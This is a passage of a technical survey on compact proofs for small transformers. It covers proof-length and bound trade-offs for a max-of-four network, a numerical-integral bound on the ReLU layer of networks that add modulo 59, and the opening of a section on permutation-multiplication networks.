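The methods described so far multiply out the weight matrices to get complete tables. For EQKE, the table of attention scores, this takes work proportional to $v^2d$, where $v$ is the vocabulary size and $d$ is the width of the vectors. But EQKE is nearly rank one, so one column and one row describe most of it. The verifier can get these from the smaller factor matrices with work proportional to $vd^2$. It then has to bound the remainder.

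Adding the same amount to all four scores doesn't change the softmax, so only the differences within a row of the remainder matter. The plain method bounds these differences using the remainder's largest singular value, $\sigma$. Multiplying a vector by the remainder scales its length by at most $\sigma$. Subtracting one entry of a row from another is the same as multiplying the row by a vector with one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so no difference can exceed $\sqrt2\,\sigma$.

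The max row-diff trick bounds the same differences in another way. If the remainder is a product $AB$ and $a$ is a row of $A$, then

$$\max_{i,j}\big[(aB)_i-(aB)_j\big]\;\le\;\sum_k |a_k|\,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj}).$$

The difference on the left equals $\sum_k a_k(B_{ki}-B_{kj})$, and each term is at most $|a_k|$ times the spread (largest entry minus smallest) of row $k$ of $B$. The verifier computes the spreads once and reuses them for every row of $A$, so it never multiplies $A$ by $B$.

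The trick doesn't account for cancellation. For example, if $a=(1,-1)$ and the rows of $B$ are $(3,1)$ and $(2,0)$, then $aB=(1,1)$ and the true difference is 0, but the trick gives $2+2=4$.

Gross and colleagues use the same methods on EU. They find no comparable shortcut for EVOU, the table of what attention to each number adds to the logits, so every strategy multiplies that table out in full.

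### What the shorter proofs establish

The table gives averages over the 151 networks. "Quadratic" strategies also avoid multiplying the factor matrices together, so the work on the compressed part grows only as $vd$. The last column measures how much a proof leaves unexplained.

| Strategy | Bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
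| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank QK, singular values only | 0.284 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | 0.000003 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic QK | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

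The best sub-cubic proof takes about a sixteenth of the computation of the cubic proof, but its accuracy bound is lower by a quarter of all lists. Leaving out mean+diff halves the bound without shortening the proof. Using only singular values for the direct path reduces the bound to 0.000003 of all lists, or about 57 lists. The verifier treats the 64 lists of four equal numbers exactly, so it probably proved nothing about any other list. Running the network on a few dozen lists takes about as much computation and proves about as much.

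The more elaborate strategies save no computation at this size. Low-rank QK takes more operations than the plain sub-cubic proof. Its advantage appears as the vocabulary grows, but here the vocabulary is only twice as large as the width of the vectors, so $v^2d$ is just twice $vd^2$. Multiplying out EVOU alone also takes about half a million operations, a quarter of 2²¹, and that number grows as $v^2d$ in every strategy.

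The sub-cubic proofs' advantage over the cubic proof grows with the vocabulary. For lists of ten numbers, they need about 32 times fewer operations with a vocabulary of 64 (2²³ instead of 2²⁸) and about 128 times fewer with a vocabulary of 128 (2²⁴ instead of 2³¹). The sub-cubic strategies still differ by at most a factor of two. Their bounds remain fairly strong on longer lists, and the best still proves an accuracy of 0.561 for lists of twenty.

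### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues measure how much interpretation a proof uses by its unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behavior in full, given the proof's structural assumptions. A verifier relies on known structure for some parts of the network and treats the others as black boxes, computing their values one by one. Each black box adds one dimension for each number needed to specify it. For example, a function that assigns two real numbers to each of 64 inputs adds 128 dimensions.

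The brute-force proof treats the whole network as one black box that produces 64 logits for each of 64⁴ lists, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ dimensions. The network has only 8,320 weights, but the proof doesn't use how they determine the logits. In the cubic proof, the black boxes are evidently the five tables, whose 12,800 entries round to 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs have 2¹³ or 2¹² dimensions. EVOU alone has 2¹² entries, so a proof that treats it as a black box can't go much lower.

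Most of this reduction comes from dividing the network into five tables, which takes the count from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁴ and works for an untrained network too. Only the last factor of two to four depends on facts about these particular trained networks, such as the nearly rank-one attention table.

### Whether short proofs require understanding

Across the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues plot (the 100 sub-cubic ones, the cubic proof and brute force), shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call the correlation suggestive and conclude that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding". In conversation with Filan, Gross went further and said that finding reasonably short proofs is in some sense "understanding-complete", meaning as hard as understanding the network.

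The correlation only weakly supports either claim. A table that a verifier has to go through entry by entry adds to both the operations and the unexplained dimensions, so the two measures would be correlated whatever the network had learned. The points on the plot also aren't independent, because the same researchers derived all the strategies from one interpretation, and 100 of the strategies combine the same few parts. Nobody tried to write short proofs without the interpretation or had a program search for them, so the plot can't rule them out.

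Comparisons between individual strategies are more convincing. Mean+diff uses the fact that some quantities hardly depend on the last number, which doubles the bound without lengthening the proof. The failures support the same conclusion. The researchers could not shorten the treatment of EVOU, and they also lack an account of how the factor matrices produce its copying pattern. This evidence supports a narrower claim, that the known short proofs for these networks depend on knowing where the tables do and don't vary.

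A compact proof can leave out much of what a person would want to know about the model. The low-rank QK proof is the first in the series to use anything like the fact that larger numbers get more attention. Gross told Filan that none of the proofs use the fact that the attention score rises almost linearly with the size of the number. Gross and colleagues expect that an automatic search for compact proofs wouldn't reveal such a pattern, because no proof of this length needs it.

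The proofs provide some understanding of the network. Replacing each row of EU with the average row barely lowers the bound, so the researchers infer that the direct path hardly depends on the last number. They also suggest trying several strategies on one network to see which gives the tightest bound. If subtracting averages helps, for example, the rows of some matrix share a component.

Among proofs of one type, a more faithful description of the network gives a better bound, but across all the strategies, those that use more of the interpretation give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses the trend found within each one, so the overall trend need not count against the interpretation. The types of proof that use more of the interpretation also compress the network more, and since the interpretation is only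 approximate, stronger compression discards more of what the network does.

### One proof length, 151 networks

Another test compares the 151 networks under the same strategy. The verifier does the same amount of work on each network, but the interpretation fits some networks better than others. For strategies that treat EQKE as rank one, the ratio of its first singular value to its second measures the fit. It averages about 620, with a standard deviation of 130.

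Gross and colleagues plotted the tightness of the bound against this ratio. With the plain singular-value method, tightness rises by 0.0002 for each unit of the ratio, so a ratio one standard deviation above average corresponds to a gain of about 2.6 percentage points. A linear fit explains 41% of the variation in tightness between networks (R² = 0.41). In the other settings, the share is 37% for lists of five, 23% for lists of ten, 22% for lists of twenty, and 42% for lists of ten with the larger vocabulary.

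The 41% figure is the most favorable, because this strategy has the clearest trend of all those plotted. The trend is also partly built into the method, which bounds the error at roughly $\sqrt2$ times the second singular value, so a larger second value loosens the bound almost by definition. The experiment confirms that better descriptions give tighter bounds when length is fixed, but the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had measured faithfulness by a quantity that doesn't enter the proof.

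### Why small leftovers ruin a bound

The shortest proofs give the weakest bounds because of noise in EQKE, not because the interpretation missed a mechanism the network uses. EQKE is a product of four matrices: the embedding table, $W_Q$, the transpose of $W_K$, and the embedding table again. Each factor can be split into a simple part, made of its one or two leading directions, and a leftover. The verifier handles every product that involves a simple part exactly and with little computation. The remaining term is the product of the four leftovers, whose entries look like random numbers.

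This product is harmless. In the closely studied network, no two entries in a row of it differ by more than 1.85. On the same scale, the attention score rises by about 7 when a number increases by one, so the leftovers shift attention by about a quarter of a step. Gross thinks that removing the remainder altogether slightly improves the network, as he told Filan. The difficulty is to prove that the product is small without multiplying it out. Gross and colleagues tried several methods, and the last column converts their results into steps of number size:

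| Method | Bound on the difference | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff after multiplying some of the factors | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four factors, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff applied to one factor after another | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

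The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Only the last two methods meet the target for the shortest proofs, which is to need no more work than reading each weight a fixed number of times. The Frobenius bound is useless because it allows an error of 390 steps in a vocabulary that spans 63.

For example, suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If all the terms have the same sign, the sum has size 10. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel and the sum typically has size $0.01\times\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.3. A verifier that uses only the sizes of the terms has to allow for 10, more than thirty times the typical value. Adding the signed terms would avoid this, but doing so for every entry of a table is the multiplication that the proof was meant to avoid. Each entry in the product of the four leftovers is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms,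 so the worst case can exceed the typical one by even more.

Multiplying the norms of the factors gives an overestimate for a similar reason. The result would be accurate only if each matrix's output pointed in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Unrelated matrices rarely line up this way, but a proof can't rely on that.

A rough calculation shows how this lowers the accuracy bound. If the leftovers could shift attention by 14 steps, the verifier can't prove that 40 gets more attention than 27. Suppose the gap must be three steps wider before the smaller numbers become harmless. The verifier can then count only lists whose largest number is at least 17 above every smaller number, and those make up (48/64)⁴, or 31.6%, of the total. The quadratic QK proof establishes an average accuracy bound of 0.316. The exact match is a coincidence, because the calculation ignores the rest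 of the network, but it suggests that the error bound on attention explains most of the drop in the accuracy bound.

Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless noise, meaning that they found no pattern a proof could use, but the leftovers aren't completely random. When the team replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random values of similar size, the largest difference within a row was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The trained network's value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. The network's errors are larger where the numbers are larger, possibly because a large maximum usually exceeds the other numbers by a wide margin, so noise there does less harm.

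Filan asked why one shouldn't just multiply the matrices, since this takes far less work than running a network on every input. Gross agreed that this would be practical, even in large networks, but he was concerned about networks with nonlinear layers between the matrices. One can't multiply through a nonlinear layer, and accounting for all the ways the noise might interact with that layer comes close to running the network on every input.

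### Removing the noise, or giving up the worst case

The October 2024 slides from the Topos Institute list fixing the noise first among the open problems for larger networks and give three options: fine-tuning, sampling, and heuristic arguments, which estimate typical behavior instead of bounding the worst case. Gross described the state of each option in the March 2025 interview with Filan and added a fourth.

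Fine-tuning trains the finished network a little further to shrink the useless leftovers. Gross was advising projects testing whether this could suppress the noise enough for a proof. The resulting theorem would be about the altered network, so the approach suits people who are free to change the model they use. For the network with four numbers, a modest improvement might be enough. The leftover term is a product of four matrices, so halving the entries of all four would divide the bound of 97 by sixteen, bringing it to about 6, which is less than one step.

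In a larger network the same weights serve many purposes, so what is noise for one computation may be essential to another, and training can't remove such noise. For this case Gross suggested derandomization, which means replacing a random arrangement that happens to work with a systematic one. His example was a set of random vectors in a space of many dimensions. Almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular and so barely interfere, but confirming this for 1,000 vectors takes 499,500 comparisons. With systematically chosen vectors, a short argument could cover every pair. Gross presented this as a direction for research and had no method for rearranging a trained network in this way.

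Filan himself proposed computing a random sample of the entries in the product of the leftovers. If those were small, one could infer with high probability, though not with certainty, that most of the others were small too. A sample can easily miss a single large entry, since 64 random entries out of 4,096 would include it less than 2% of the time. Missing it matters little for average accuracy, because one entry affects only the lists that contain a particular pair of numbers. Gross liked the idea and was looking for somebody to work on it with him, but he had not worked out how to combine samples from different paths through a network when those paths share some of the same matrices.

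Heuristic arguments would treat the leftovers as unrelated random numbers, which gives 0.3 instead of 10 for the sum of 1,000 terms. Like ARC's estimate for this network, this result has no guarantee. Gross would use such arguments only for the parts of a network that are hard to prove things about.

In his own work on language models, Gross set the problem aside. He told Filan that how errors grow as they pass through a network is uninteresting because it is much the same in every network, and that he would rather measure the errors that come from gaps in the interpretation. He does not expect useful compact proofs about large models as companies now train them. He thinks they might become possible where the stakes are high enough that a developer is willing to change the model to fit the proof.

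## Addition modulo 59: bounding a nonlinear layer as a numerical integral

The network that finds the largest of four numbers has no ReLU layer, so a verifier can multiply its weights out into five tables. A ReLU layer prevents that multiplication. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a stack of $k$ matrices, each of size $m \times m$. The stack is equivalent to one matrix with $m^2$ entries, however large $k$ is, but if a ReLU follows each matrix, a full description may need all $km^2$ entries. A proof that treats a ReLU layer as a black box has to run it on every input. Yip and colleagues wanted to bound a trained ReLU layer without doing that, and chose networks that add modulo 59.

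Addition modulo 59 gives the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 59, so 30 and 40 give 11. There are only 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs, and running the network on all of them takes almost no time. The proof is therefore useful only as a measure of how well somebody understands the layer.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They found that its embedding places the numbers on a handful of circles, each with its own frequency. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is the modulus. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does this by multiplying sines and cosines, as in

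$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b .$$

The logit for an answer $c$ is a weighted sum of $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. For a wrong answer, the cosine can be close to 1 at one frequency but rarely at all of them. For example, the main network of Yip and colleagues uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. When the right answer is 11, the wrong answer 16 is five steps away. At frequency 12, five steps make 60/59 of a full turn, so the cosine for 16 is 0.99. At frequency 18, five steps end almost half a turn from the start, so the cosine is −0.99.

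This procedure is the clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described an alternative that they found in networks with constant attention, trained to add modulo 59. Such a network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on the line through the center at angle $\omega(a+b)/2$, and its distance from the center is $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$. The network then has to double the angle, which gives the logits

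$$|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|\;\cos(\omega(a+b-c)) .$$

The first factor is the weak point of the pizza algorithm. If $a$ and $b$ lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the center and every answer gets nearly the same logit. For $a = 30$ and $b = 40$, the factor is 0.99 at frequencies 12 and 18 and 0.66 at frequency 22, but only 0.19 at frequency 21.

Both accounts rely on the ReLU layer for a decisive step, but neither explains how the trained layer performs it. Nanda and colleagues computed the layer's output for all pairs and found that the expected sines and cosines accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the relevant directions. Zhong and colleagues also compared their formula with outputs for all pairs. They gave a small worked example based on the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$, but noted that trained networks use something more complicated.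 Because both checks cover every pair, they are brute force in terms of proof length.

### Neurons with one frequency and a doubled phase

Yip and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer with vectors of 128 entries and a ReLU layer of 512 neurons. A neuron here is one entry of the vector that the ReLU acts on. The attention is fixed at ½ for every token, so everything before the ReLU is linear. The researchers trained the network on 80% of the pairs until it was right on all 3,481. Apart from a small part of the signal that bypasses the ReLU layer, each logit is a sum of 512 contributions, one per neuron.

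Almost every neuron responds to a single frequency, and its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency. For most neurons, that frequency accounts for over 96% of the variance in the input. The 512 neurons therefore fall into four groups by frequency. Within a group, neuron $i$ receives the waves $\cos(\omega a+\phi_i)$ and $\cos(\omega b+\phi_i)$, where $\phi_i$ is the neuron's phase. Its weight to the answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(\omega c+2\phi_i)$, so the output phase is twice the input phase. At frequency 12 this holds almost exactly (R² above 0.99). The phases in a group also cover the whole circle. At frequency 12 the gaps between them average 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons in that group.

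Earlier researchers had noticed the single frequencies. The doubled phases and their spread around the circle let one replace the sum over neurons with an integral.

### From a sum over neurons to an integral

Write $s=\omega(a+b)/2$ and $t=\omega c$. A neuron's input is the average of its two waves:

$$\tfrac12\cos(\omega a+\phi_i)+\tfrac12\cos(\omega b+\phi_i)=\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)\,\cos(s+\phi_i).$$

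The first factor is the same for every neuron in the group. Because ReLU$(rx)=r\,$ReLU$(x)$ for any positive $r$, its absolute value can be moved outside the ReLU, where it becomes the weak factor of the pizza algorithm. Only its sign, $\sigma=\pm1$, stays inside. Apart from that factor, the group contributes

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sigma\cos(s+\phi_i)\big)\cos(t+2\phi_i),$$

where $w_i$ combines the strengths of the neuron's input and output weights.

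Now draw each neuron as a rectangle. Its width is $w_i$ and its height is the rest of the expression, evaluated at $\phi_i$. If the neurons are sorted by phase and the rectangles placed side by side, their total area approximates the area under a curve. With more and more neurons, the sum approaches

$$I=\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sigma\cos(s+\phi)\big)\cos(t+2\phi)\,d\phi .$$

Take $\sigma=1$ and substitute $\theta=s+\phi$. The second cosine becomes $\cos(2\theta-(2s-t))$. The ReLU removes everything except the stretch where $\cos\theta$ is positive, so

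$$I=\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,\big[\cos2\theta\,\cos(2s-t)+\sin2\theta\,\sin(2s-t)\big]\,d\theta .$$

The sine term cancels because $\cos\theta\sin2\theta$ takes opposite values at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. In the other term, $\cos\theta\cos2\theta=\tfrac12(\cos\theta+\cos3\theta)$, and its integral is $\tfrac12(2-\tfrac23)=\tfrac23$. Since $2s-t=\omega(a+b-c)$,

$$I=\tfrac23\cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

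If $\sigma=-1$, shifting $\theta$ by half a turn restores the positive sign and changes $2\theta$ by a full turn, so the result is the same. The factor ⅔ is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

The formula shows how the layer doubles the angle. A wave with its negative half cut off contains a component at twice the original frequency, and output weights with doubled phases pick out that component while the rest cancels. Zhong and colleagues' approximation is the crudest case of the same scheme, since the absolute-value version of the sum gives $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ with just two phases, 0 and $\pi/2$. The trained network uses more than a hundred. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the result, presents this as evidence against treating neurons merely as switches that test for features,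 because here a group of neurons jointly computes a continuous quantity.

### Bounding the error by the slope

The verifier has to bound the difference between the area under the curve and the area of the rectangles, because an integral with a neat value doesn't by itself prove anything about a layer with finitely many neurons.

Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two parts, ReLU$(x)=x/2+|x|/2$. The part $x/2$ integrates to zero, so there is no sensible relative error for it. Because it is linear, one can also multiply it out into a table, as in the network for the largest of four numbers. The bound covers the part with the absolute value. Leaving out the constant ½, the curve is

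$$h(\phi)=|\cos(s+\phi)|\,\cos(t+2\phi),$$

and its integral over the circle is $\tfrac43\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$.

Scale the widths so that they add up to $2\pi$, and let the rectangle of neuron $i$ run from $v_{i-1}$ to $v_i$. Within it, the true curve at $x$ can differ from the height $h(\phi_i)$ by at most the distance between $x$ and $\phi_i$ times the steepest slope. Hence

$$\Big|\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}h(x)\,dx-\sum_i w_i\,h(\phi_i)\Big|\;\le\;2\sum_i\int_{v_{i-1}}^{v_i}|x-\phi_i|\,dx .$$

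The 2 is a bound on the absolute value of the slope. Up to sign, the slope is $\sin u\cos v+2\cos u\sin v$, where $u=s+\phi$ and $v=t+2\phi$. For any $u$, its absolute value is at most $\sqrt{\sin^2u+4\cos^2u}$, which never exceeds 2.

The right-hand side does not depend on $a$, $b$ or $c$, because the inputs and the answer only change the shifts $s$ and $t$, and the slope limit holds for all shifts. One sum over the neurons therefore covers every pair of inputs and every possible answer. Running the layer on all pairs would take about 456 million multiplications, since it has two matrices of 512 × 128 entries. The bound takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons, and evaluating the formula at the 59 possible sums adds 59 more.

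The verifier can tighten the bound in two ways. Because the curve repeats after half a turn, it can fold the phases from one half of the circle onto the other, which gives narrower rectangles. It can also choose where on the circle the first rectangle starts. The verifier must then add an error term to the bound, because the output phases $\psi_i$ are only approximately twice the input phases $\phi_i$. A cosine never changes faster than its angle, so this extra error is at most $\sum_i w_i|\psi_i-2\phi_i|$.

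The results for the main network are as follows, with small discrepancies due to rounding:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from the spacing of the phases | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Bound from inexact doubling | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Total as relative error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| True relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

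The relative error is the total divided by 0.85, the average size of the integral. Always guessing zero for the layer's output requires no knowledge of the layer and would be off by 0.85 on average, so a relative error of 1 or more is vacuous. All four bounds have relative errors below 1.

The bounds are still about eleven to sixteen times the true error, which Yip and colleagues found by brute force. The rectangles overstate the area where they are crowded and understate it where they are sparse. These errors partly cancel, but the bound adds their absolute values. Yip and colleagues would like to use the cancellation but don't know how to compute it efficiently. Structureless noise in the earlier network's attention scores posed a similar difficulty, because an efficient bound there also had to ignore signs.

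The bound nevertheless implies that the phases and weights in the trained network are laid out more evenly than they would be by chance. At frequency 12, the spacing bound without folding is 0.59, so a point on the circle is on average about 0.05 radians from the phase of the rectangle that covers it. If the 116 phases were independent random draws with equal weights, that distance would be 0.13 radians by a rough calculation, and the bound would be about 1.7, twice the average size of the integral.

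### How many networks fit the pattern

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. Most of the networks use three to five frequencies. In 100 of them, every neuron has the same main frequency on its input and output sides, excluding neurons dominated by a constant term. In another 27, the two main frequencies differ in fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons.

The researchers calculated bounds for the 100 networks that fit completely. These networks contain 358 network-frequency pairs, and in 295 of them (82%) the errors measured by brute force are all below 0.1. For these 295 pairs, the median bound is 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the guess of zero, so the median relative error is 0.47. About 99% of the bounds are below 0.85.

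The main network is thus not an exception, but the median describes only a selected group. A third of the networks were dropped before any bound was calculated, and the rest were then filtered by their true errors, which are known only from the enumeration that a compact proof is supposed to replace. A verifier can work without such filters, because a network that doesn't fit the interpretation gets a poor bound. The distribution of bounds over all 151 networks would better show how often the interpretation works.

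### No accuracy for the whole network

The theorem bounds one part of the layer's output. It doesn't prove that the network correctly adds any particular pair of numbers or any given share of pairs.

Applying the method to the whole ReLU instead of only the absolute-value part halves the integral's average size to 0.42, but the total bounds only fall to 0.55, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34. The bound for frequency 12 becomes vacuous and the others are nearly vacuous. Treating the linear part separately avoids this, but Yip and colleagues did not combine the two parts into a bound on the logits. They also left out the biases, the signal that bypasses the layer, and the part of each neuron's input outside its main frequency.

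The estimate of the computation required is also incomplete. The sum over neurons is quick to compute once the phases are known, but a full proof would also have to establish that the weights form these waves. Going through the table of 59 × 512 neuron inputs already takes longer than the sum. Yip and colleagues list the parameters that a less compute-intensive description of the whole network would need and leave constructing it to future work.

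Even if all this were settled, the present bounds would be too loose to use directly. Suppose the four frequencies count equally and $a=b$, so that all of them are at full strength. In units of the integral, the logit for the right answer is then about 3.0 larger than the logit for the answer three above it. The four bounds add up to 1.86 for each logit, which allows an error of 3.7 in the difference between the two. A verifier could do better by bounding the difference directly, but nobody has published one that does this for these networks.

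### A second frequency where the pizza is weak

When Yip and colleagues fitted the logits of the main network, the clock formula gave a higher R² (0.98) than the pizza formula (0.86), although constant attention is supposed to produce the pizza algorithm. For the absolute-value part of the ReLU alone, the pizza formula fit better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock. Something in the linear part must be making the output more like that of a clock.

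The explanation lies in the small remainder of each neuron's input. Its second-largest wave usually has twice the main frequency. For neurons with frequency 12 it is 24, and for those with frequency 22 it is 44, which is equivalent to 15 because a cosine with frequency 44 takes the same values on whole numbers as one with frequency 59 − 44. The phase of this second wave is about $2\phi_i+\pi$. Its frequency already matches the doubled angle, so the linear part of the ReLU can pass it on without any help from the nonlinearity. Summed over the neurons, it adds to each logit a positive multiple of

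$$-\cos(\omega(a-b))\,\cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

When $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other on the circle, the pizza factor is zero and $\cos(\omega(a-b))=-1$, so the new term favors the right answer most strongly. When $a=b$, the new term works against the right answer, but the pizza factor is largest.

For 30 and 40 at frequency 21, the pizza factor is 0.19 and the second factor is 0.93. The coefficients Yip and colleagues list suggest that the second term is roughly a quarter as strong as the first, which would raise the total from 0.19 to 0.42. At frequency 12, the total would fall from 0.99 to 0.75. Over all differences between $a$ and $b$, the factor would range from about 0.25 to 0.75 instead of from 0 to 1, which is closer to the constant factor in the clock formula.

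This calculation is simplified, because the neuron applies the ReLU to the sum of both waves. Yip and colleagues show in an appendix that in the limit of many neurons, the logits still have the form $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$ times a factor that depends only on $a-b$. The effect also appears in other networks, where the second wave has twice the main frequency in about 84% of neurons.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen the extra circles, which they called accompanying pizzas, and derived the same formula for their effect. They concluded that these circles matter little for the final predictions, since the main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy. But in another of their tests, keeping only the three largest circles in the embedding reduced accuracy to 91.4%, and including the accompanying ones brought it back to 100%. The two papers are compatible if the second frequency mostly increases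 the right answer's margin over the others and only occasionally changes which answer the model gives.

### Later work on the same task

No later work appears to have tightened the error bound for trained weights, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 test or revise the interpretation behind it.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They trained hundreds of networks to add modulo 59, with constant and with trainable attention, and examined the neurons' inputs one frequency at a time. In both designs, these inputs form the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm predicts. The same was true of a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had made public. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". Together with the fits by Yip and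 colleagues, this suggests that the networks begin their computation like a pizza and end with logits close to those of a clock. The numerical integral might then also apply to networks with trainable attention, although the derivation above assumes constant attention.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed the doubled phases and their even spread in a simpler network without attention. They trained 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network stayed perfectly accurate with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but its accuracy fell to 4.1%, about chance, with $x$. This supports Yip and colleagues' decision to treat the absolute value as the part of the ReLU that the computation depends on.

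He and colleagues also calculated the exact logits of an idealized model, a simplified network that follows the interpretation perfectly. It uses $x^2$ instead of the ReLU, contains every frequency equally often, and has phases that balance exactly. Its logits have a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at $2a$ and $2b$. The idealized model is therefore always right. The false peaks also shed light on the second frequency in the networks of Yip and colleagues, because its contribution can be rewritten as

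$$-\tfrac12\big[\cos(\omega(2a-c))+\cos(\omega(2b-c))\big].$$

Summed over many frequencies, this is a pair of dips at $c=2a$ and $c=2b$, exactly where the idealized model has its false peaks.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) offers an explanation for the number of frequencies. It considers idealized logits that are a sum of $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$ over randomly chosen frequencies $\omega$, and proves that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from all others with high probability. For a modulus of 59, the paper's inequality implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer's logit, which is 4, more than 0.4 above every other logit. This fits the three to five frequencies found in most of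 the 151 networks.

Other designs need a different error bound. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks to add modulo 97 with separate input weights for the two numbers. Their input weights are close to square waves, which jump between two levels, instead of cosines. The output phase is the sum of the two input phases, or double the input phase when the two are equal. But a curve with jumps has no limit on its slope, so the inequality with the factor 2 would not hold, and a verifier would need another way to control the error near the jumps. The networks of Yip and colleagues do not have this square-wave pattern, since the main frequency of a square wave accounts for only about 81% of its variance, well below the 96% that they found in most neurons.

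Swaroop also proves that idealized models with either kind of wave and random phases approach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a similar theorem for cosine weights, in which the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1. In Swaroop's experiments, such models with cosine weights reached 37% accuracy with 64 neurons, 98% with 256, and 99.99% with 512. These theorems explain why wide networks can add in this way, but they concern weights drawn at random from a formula. The bound by Yip and colleagues applies to the weights that training produced, though it is weaker and covers only part of a layer.

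Yip and colleagues call their approach the infinite-width lens. Whether it extends to other tasks depends on finding a suitable ordering of the neurons. The neurons must line up along a single variable, here the phase, so that the output changes smoothly from one to the next, with weights that match the spacing. It also helps if the resulting integral has a closed form. Yip and colleagues describe the process as highly labor-intensive and think practical use would require automated tools, perhaps ones that approximate each layer by the first few terms of a Fourier series.

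## Multiplying permutations: a proof that separates rival explanations

For networks that add modulo 59, the published bound covers only part of one layer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, proved bounds on the accuracy of whole networks for a related task, multiplying permutations. Other researchers had published two conflicting explanations of how such networks work, so the task was also a test of whether compact proofs can be used to distinguish a better explanation from a worse one.

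### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation of the numbers 1 to 5 sends each number to one of the five, with no two sent to the same number. There are 120 such permutations. The product $xy$ means applying $y$ first and then $x$, and the order matters. If $x$ swaps 1 and 2 and $y$ swaps 2 and 3, then $xy$ sends 3 to 1, but $yx$ sends 3 to 2.

The 120 permutations form a group. Multiplying two of them always gives another, the identity permutation changes nothing, and every permutation $x$ has an inverse $x^{-1}$ that undoes it. (The numbers 0 to 58 with addition modulo 59 also form a group.)

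The 24 permutations that leave 5 in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Multiplying all its members by one fixed permutation gives a coset. For example, following each of the 24 with the swap of 1 and 5 gives the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1. The subgroup has five such cosets, one for each number that 5 can go to. Multiplying on the other side sorts the permutations by which number goes to 5 instead.

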